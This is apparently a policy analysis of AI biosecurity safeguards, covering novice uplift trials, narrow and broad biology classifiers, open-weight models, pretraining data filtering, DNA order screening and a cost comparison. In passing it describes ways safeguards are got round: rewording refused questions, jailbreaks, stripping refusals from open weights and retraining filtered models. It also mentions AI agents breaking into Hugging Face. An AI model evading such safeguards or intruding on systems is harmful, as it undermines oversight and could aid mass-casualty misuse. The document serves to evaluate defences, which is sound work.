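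The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and typically did so about six days sooner. Participants with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural stages that the team tracked. After seeing the results, the team pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even a lower chance of success.

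The trial was too small to measure what it set out to. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they observed, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that models don't help, though it is better evidence that they didn't help novices enormously.

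The paper states that the models "did not have safety classifiers enabled", so the trial did not directly test blocking, but it does suggest an upper limit on what blocking could have achieved. If a model makes success at a task 1.4 times as likely, a filter that removed all its help would lower a novice's chance of success from, say, 14% to 10%. This limit applies only to novices, to 2025 models and to the tasks in the trial, where the team supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

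The ceiling probably rises as models improve, because part of the difficulty was bad advice. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, since the models often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations, in work summarised by Homeland Security News Wire. They found that models frequently gave incorrect advice and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. A better model can fix the bad advice, though perhaps not the lack of hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

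### Novices working on a computer

The benefit was much larger on tasks that required no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and film alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did a single task, either with or without the models.

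Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without them, while experts without models scored 0.222. The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

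Access to models made a clear difference on every set except a long virology design task, where participants with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone had been given the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. If they are right, a model's help on that task was about as useful as a good reference, and blocking that help would barely slow someone who already had the reference.

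The paper's conclusion that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use has attracted attention. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite safeguards. This figure comes from notes that participants wrote after each task. A language model searched the notes for complaints about refusals or filters, and 89.6% is the share in which it found none. The listed prompts for the notes covered moments when the model was unhelpful or frustrating, but not safeguards. Someone who met a refusal, reworded the question and moved on might never have mentioned it.

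The paper doesn't state whether classifiers were active. Participants used the models through a tool that the researchers provided, which may not have had the same filters as the public products. When the team ran four models on the long virology task without a human, two refused most or all of the prompts. Some safeguard was clearly working, but it could have been the models' refusal training rather than a classifier. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with its ASL-3 classifiers. The study is good evidence that novices can get a lot of help with computer-based dual-use problems, but it provides almost no evidence about how well classifiers prevent this.

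Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible wrong answer might deter misuse better than a refusal, since a determined person who is refused will know to look elsewhere. They didn't test this as a safeguard. Real misuse is rare, so a company that secretly gave wrong answers to flagged requests would mostly mislead honest scientists.

The two trials used models of the same generation, and their results are reasonably consistent. Models helped a great deal with finding and interpreting information and much less with finishing laboratory work. A novice's project seems to include many steps where the model's answer doesn't decide the outcome, which puts it nearer the bottom of the table in the multi-step example than the top.

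### What developers say about skilled attackers

Anthropic widened its biology filter out of concern about well-resourced attackers, but neither trial included them. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such attackers, even though it placed the model below CB-2.

Part of the evidence was an exercise on paper. According to a summary of the system card, Anthropic found that teams of generalist biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. If that holds up, a group with money but no leading specialist could plan more ambitious work than before. In the novice trials, too, models were most useful for planning. The exercise doesn't show that the teams could have carried out their plans.

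Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and later did the same for Mythos 5.2. It thinks, also with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, gives only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. A classifier on Sonnet 5 therefore has less misuse to prevent than the same classifier on Mythos.

These are Anthropic's judgements about its own products, and it could benefit from either conclusion. A finding of serious risk supports its case for wide filters, while a finding that a model is below CB-2 makes the model easier to release. The statement about Mythos 5 is still informative, because Anthropic had commercial reasons not to make it. But it describes the model without safeguards and doesn't include an estimate of how much help the model can still give with the classifiers on.

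A funded team may need the model for only two steps, in which case the classifier in the multi-step example would reduce its chance of finishing by a factor of only 1.5. If a partial answer were nearly useless on those steps, with a success chance of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the factor would be 2.4. For such a team, the main effect of a classifier may be lost time, which the calculation leaves out because it covers only whether the team finishes.

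Newer tests measure more of what a model can do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several from OpenAI's November release. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. In another, by Sequitur Research, it completes as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. Such tests could eventually show whether automation removes the need for manual skill, the lack of which held back the novices in the 2025 trial. They involve no human attacker, so they can't show how much a person gains from the model or loses when a classifier blocks its answers.

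### The comparison that nobody has published

A trial could measure the value of blocking directly by giving two groups the same model, with the classifiers on for one group and off for the other, and comparing how far each group gets. No published trial appears to have done this.

The closest evidence on this question is an automated comparison of two OpenAI models. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations in October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but looser limits on what it will answer. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. When refusals were counted as wrong, Rosalind scored 78.3% and Astra scored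 63.3%.

The stricter product therefore still gave about four-fifths as many correct answers as the looser one. The reduction is modest, but the test measures general knowledge of the subject, and both products are supposed to refuse requests for help making weapons. The extra refusals may also come from differences in how Astra's instructions or behaviour learned in training are applied, rather than from a classifier.

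Looking only at final refusals can make an added filter seem responsible for refusals that came from the provider's own safeguards. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) examined six combinations of commercial models and outside filters. Two passed its test, which required restricting dual-use requests more than harmless ones without blocking too much ordinary biology. In both, the provider's own refusals accounted for the whole gap of 55.3 percentage points between dual-use and harmless requests. The added filter contributed nothing in one case and narrowed the gap by 4.3 points in the other.

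Mahato also tried using language models to judge how much risky information remained in the answers users received. None of the models passed the reliability checks set in advance, so Mahato does not claim that the filters removed dangerous content or reduced biological risk.

A human trial would be possible but difficult. Participants would have to work on harmless tasks, which a weapons classifier is supposed to allow, so the researchers would need to train a stand-in classifier to block them. They would also need about 430 participants in each group, far more than Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in completion from 10% to 5%. Measuring progress through the individual stages, where the 2025 trial found its clearest pattern, would probably require fewer participants. A third group with only the internet would show how much of the model's help the classifier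 had removed.

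## The dispute over how wide the filter should be

The companies and critics in this dispute disagree about whether to filter ordinary biology and chemistry that could also help an attacker, and about whether these subjects need a special filter at all. None of them argues that a chatbot should explain how to make a nerve agent.

A narrow filter blocks content clearly connected to weapons and allows other biology content. Anthropic used this approach for all its models until June 2026 and still uses it for Opus 5. OpenAI's approach is fairly similar, though its monitor also blocks some detailed dual-use help.

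Anthropic chose a broad filter for Fable 5 and later narrowed it. When it defended the original choice in August, it also called biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good and promised to find a way to give professional biologists access. Hindustan Times describes Anthropic as initially the most restrictive of the three big laboratories and now the most visibly uncomfortable with that position.

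The anonymous biologist whose guest post Cremieux published comes closest to rejecting special treatment for biology. The biologist accepts controls on nuclear weapons because people built them to kill, but expects products that companies build for customers to be much less dangerous. The biologist also says that few people now remember or miss the US government's former classification of cryptography as a munition. The post's alternative is to rely on ordinary law, on the grounds that drivers avoid hitting pedestrians because they would face a murder charge, not because they might lose their licence. That deterrent works less well for a pandemic, because the charge would come after the deaths and some attackers don't expect to survive.

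### Why filter one domain

The main argument for a separate weapons filter is that a single failure could kill a great many people. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra discusses a strategy for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. She points out that the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in less than two years. If a filter misses a phishing email, a few people may lose money, so a developer can reasonably accept more false alarms to prevent a pandemic than to prevent a fraud.

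A single subject is also easier to define than harm in general, though this is more true of chemistry, which has treaty schedules, than of biology. The developer can change the definition and retrain the classifier in weeks without touching the main model. The classifier can also use much less computing than general safety reasoning. Anthropic's newest system adds about 1% to the main model's computing, while safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some OpenAI launches, though the two systems do different jobs.

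### Public knowledge and disguised purposes

Critics object that the information is already in textbooks and journals. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. A model that answers follow-up questions is more useful than the papers alone, and the 2025 trials found a large benefit from such help for computer work but not for laboratory work. The objection is therefore convincing for general facts but much less so for advice on a particular failed experiment.

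Knowledge may also matter less than motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the US produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in the country's modern history remains the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use them for an attack.

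This is reassuring about biologists but less so about everyone else. Suppose one in 10 million people capable of an attack would attempt one. With 200,000 capable people, the expected number of attackers is 0.02. If AI made 100 million people capable, it would be 10. These numbers are invented, and no current model comes close to making 100 million people capable. The share of capable people who would attempt an attack might also be higher outside biology, since people who spend years training to cure diseases may be unusually unlikely to want to spread them.

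The best argument for a broad filter is that a narrow one can't reliably stop skilled attackers who disguise their work as research. Lying about the purpose of a virology request doesn't help if the filter blocks virology regardless of the stated purpose.

The most skilled attackers may not need the model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but, by themselves, "won't slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons program". A narrow filter already covers much of what a lone novice would ask, so a broad filter adds most against groups that have money and trained staff but lack the specialists a state can recruit.

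### Open-weight models

A filter on Claude or ChatGPT does not affect a model that someone has downloaded. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts open-weight models only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of the leading models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. The anonymous biologist likewise argues that, because of Chinese models, regulation would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year.

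Supporters of filtering can reply that a delay is valuable if governments use it to improve other defences. A hosted model also lets its developer notice misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic found the biology cases it published in September partly because it oversees a closed system. If the researchers in those cases had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer could have examined their conversations.

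These replies support the narrow filter more than the broad one. A trained team, the kind of user the broad filter is meant to stop, can easily run an open-weight model and remove its refusals. A novice is less likely to be able to do this, although someone else could publish a version with the refusals already removed. If the open model is nearly as good at biology as the closed one, the broad filter hinders honest researchers a lot and the team very little. The broad filter is more useful when the closed model can do something important that no open model can, so a developer should check this each time a strong open model comes out.

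Banning open-weight models would remove the problem for new releases, but it would also have drawbacks. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban such models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses.

### Lost research and who draws the line

Filters can hurt defenders. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate using closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. That case involved cybersecurity, but a biology filter could similarly block a laboratory studying a new outbreak.

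The usual reply is to give approved researchers verified access. Guerra favours "managed access and not blanket prohibitions" and cites the rules for access to human genome data as a precedent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a company event in June that AI developers could "piggyback" on drug companies' existing protocols for handling dangerous material. Anthropic's verification programme now covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

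Verification works best for people at large institutions. A drug company has a compliance department and a record of handling pathogens, while a student or an independent researcher may have neither. Verification can also let in the wrong people, since a state laboratory that could misuse the model can have excellent credentials. Guerra told Axios that she would also tier access to the biological datasets most open to misuse. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that restricting public data could slow science.

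A private company also decides which biology counts as too dangerous, and its users can't read the rules. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't name the experts the company consulted, and it illustrates the new boundary with only a diagram and a few examples. Publishing the full rules would help attackers choose their wording, which is a fair reason to withhold the details. But Anthropic published a constitution for chemical weapons in 2025, so it could presumably publish the main biology categories too.

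Government review would give the public more say. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report growing calls for the US government to set safety standards, perhaps through CAISI, instead of relying on voluntary consultation. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. A public body could review the filter's boundary without publishing it, though people may doubt its independence if the companies it reviews provide most of its budget.

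### What each alternative can stop

The table compares the filters with four other safeguards. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measured rates.

| Safeguard | Novice using a hosted model | Skilled team hiding its purpose | Person running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Stop plain requests but fail against many jailbreaks | Little effect | Easy to remove |
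| Narrow classifier | Stops most recognisable weapons requests | Misses work that looks like research | No effect |
| Broad classifier | Also blocks background biology | Withholds the best model's help | No effect |
| Removing training data | Leaves the model with less to reveal | Slows a team that can't supply the missing material | Still works after download, until someone retrains the model |
| Verified access | Keeps unapproved users on the filtered version | Stops teams that fail the checks | No effect |
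| Screening DNA orders | Can stop an order for a known dangerous sequence | May miss a new design | Works the same whichever model the person used |

Removing dangerous material from the training data could prevent a model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to review some of those documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

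The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not make them worse at unrelated subjects. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model, so an attacker with suitable text can retrain a model with a tiny fraction of the original computation.

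The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. This is a serious limit now that many models search the web. A classifier that reads the conversation can still catch information the model has just looked up.

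Anthropic got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier trained from a constitution to remove CBRN material. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

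The team found no significant loss on harmless tests. But even the unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much stronger model.

Newer methods look stronger, but researchers have tested them on small models and mostly on harmless subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both methods worked better as the models got larger, though even the largest was very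 small.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine. They filtered the data and added training steps to make the model worse at medical text. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker would then need more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone.

A developer that filters its training data gets one model for everyone, including vetted biologists. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way around this that AE Studio developed with the company. The model stores what it learns from virology texts in a separate module, which the developer can delete for the public and keep for approved users. With four such modules, each either kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 possible versions. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering.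 Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

All these methods still require someone to decide how much biology to remove. The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that removing an entire scientific domain seems to give lasting protection, while removing a niche topic doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that filtering very large datasets is expensive and prone to error. Data removal may therefore need to be broad to work, and mistakes in it are harder to correct than mistakes in a classifier. Anthropic narrowed Fable's classifier within two months, whereas a developer that had removed too much virology from the training data would have to train the model further or retrain it from scratch.

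Developers already use data removal to some extent. OpenAI says it filtered the training data of its open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge (Fortune, 2025). The developers of Evo 2, a model that works with genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers hadn't tested how well this protection resists tampering in such biological models. A chatbot's classifier doesn't cover these specialised models.

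Screening DNA orders works at a later stage, when an attacker tries to turn a sequence into physical material. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking the US government to require it. Suppliers would have to check orders for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate. Unlike a classifier, screening works against people who use open-weight models or no model at all. But CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of sequences won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms. DNA screening also doesn't help against nerve agents, or against someone who gets a pathogen from nature.

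RAND (2026) argues that no single safeguard is enough and proposes nine that work together. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of materials and customers. Three more are meant to deter attackers by giving early warning, tracing the source of an attack, and responding quickly to outbreaks. The last two detect misuse by monitoring AI models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises the report, gives the example of someone who tries several AI models and several DNA suppliers. Each company would have only one ambiguous signal, but the signals together might form a clear pattern.

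Layers of defense help most when they fail for different reasons. If a classifier and a DNA screen each miss 20% of attackers independently, only 4% get past both. But a skilled team that can disguise its questions may also be good at disguising its DNA orders, in which case more than 4% would get through. RAND's argument is still a good reason not to rely on a classifier alone, but it is a weaker guide to smaller crimes, such as a ricin poisoning, because RAND designed the strategy for events far worse than COVID-19.

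### A simple cost comparison

Let *q* be the yearly chance that an unfiltered model would enable a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise happen, *s* the share of that risk that a filter removes, *H* the harm from one catastrophe, and *R* the yearly value of the research that the filter prevents. Then

expected yearly cost = *q* × (1 − *s*) × *H* + *R*

If *q* is 1 in 10,000 and *H* is $10 trillion, the expected harm without a filter is $1 billion a year. The other figures in the table are also assumptions.

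| | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk removed (*s*) | 40% | 60% |
| Expected harm that remains | $600 million | $400 million |
| Research lost (*R*) | $10 million | $300 million |
| Expected yearly cost | $610 million | $700 million |

The narrow filter is better here by $90 million. In general, the broad filter is better when

*q* × (*s*_broad − *s*_narrow) × *H* > *R*_broad − *R*_narrow

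With these numbers, the broad filter is better when *q* is above about 1 in 6,900. If *q* were 1 in 5,000, its advantage would be $110 million. The result therefore depends on *q*, which nobody can estimate precisely enough to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 5,000.

Experts disagree widely about the size of the danger. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the Financial Times that a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident" could come within a year. In the same article, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that scientists hadn't reached a consensus on the level of risk. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

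A developer has more control over the other inputs, or can at least study them. If the broad filter removed only 45% of the risk because attackers could switch to an open-weight model, *q* would have to exceed about 1 in 1,700 to justify it. If verified access reduced the lost research from $300 million to $100 million, the broad filter would cost $500 million a year and beat the narrow one even at the original *q*. Fast, fair verification could therefore do more to settle the dispute than more debate about the probability of a catastrophe.

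### Where the sides part

Much of the disagreement is about who the likely attacker is. Anthropic's September cases involved trained researchers with suspected links to states. But Bettelheim and Owens report that over 100 national security specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Seventy percent thought AI already makes bioweapon development meaningfully more likely, or will within two to three years. People who worry mostly about unskilled individuals have little reason to block professional virology, while those who worry about well-funded groups have much more reason to, provided those groups can't get the same help elsewhere.

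People also disagree about how much detail an attacker needs. If only exact protocols matter, a narrow filter can withhold them and let the model explain everything else. Anthropic thinks other kinds of help are dangerous too, because Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and give practical support on others. On this view, a series of answers about experimental design could help an attacker even if none of them mentioned a weapon. If the anonymous biologist is right that slow experiments are the main obstacle, such answers would help an attacker less than Anthropic fears.

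The sides have the least evidence about how much research a filter prevents. A biologist blocked by Fable's filter still gets an answer from Opus 5, so the loss is the difference between what the two models would have contributed, plus the time spent rewording requests and switching models. A company could measure this loss by giving some vetted laboratories the stronger model a few months before others and comparing their progress.
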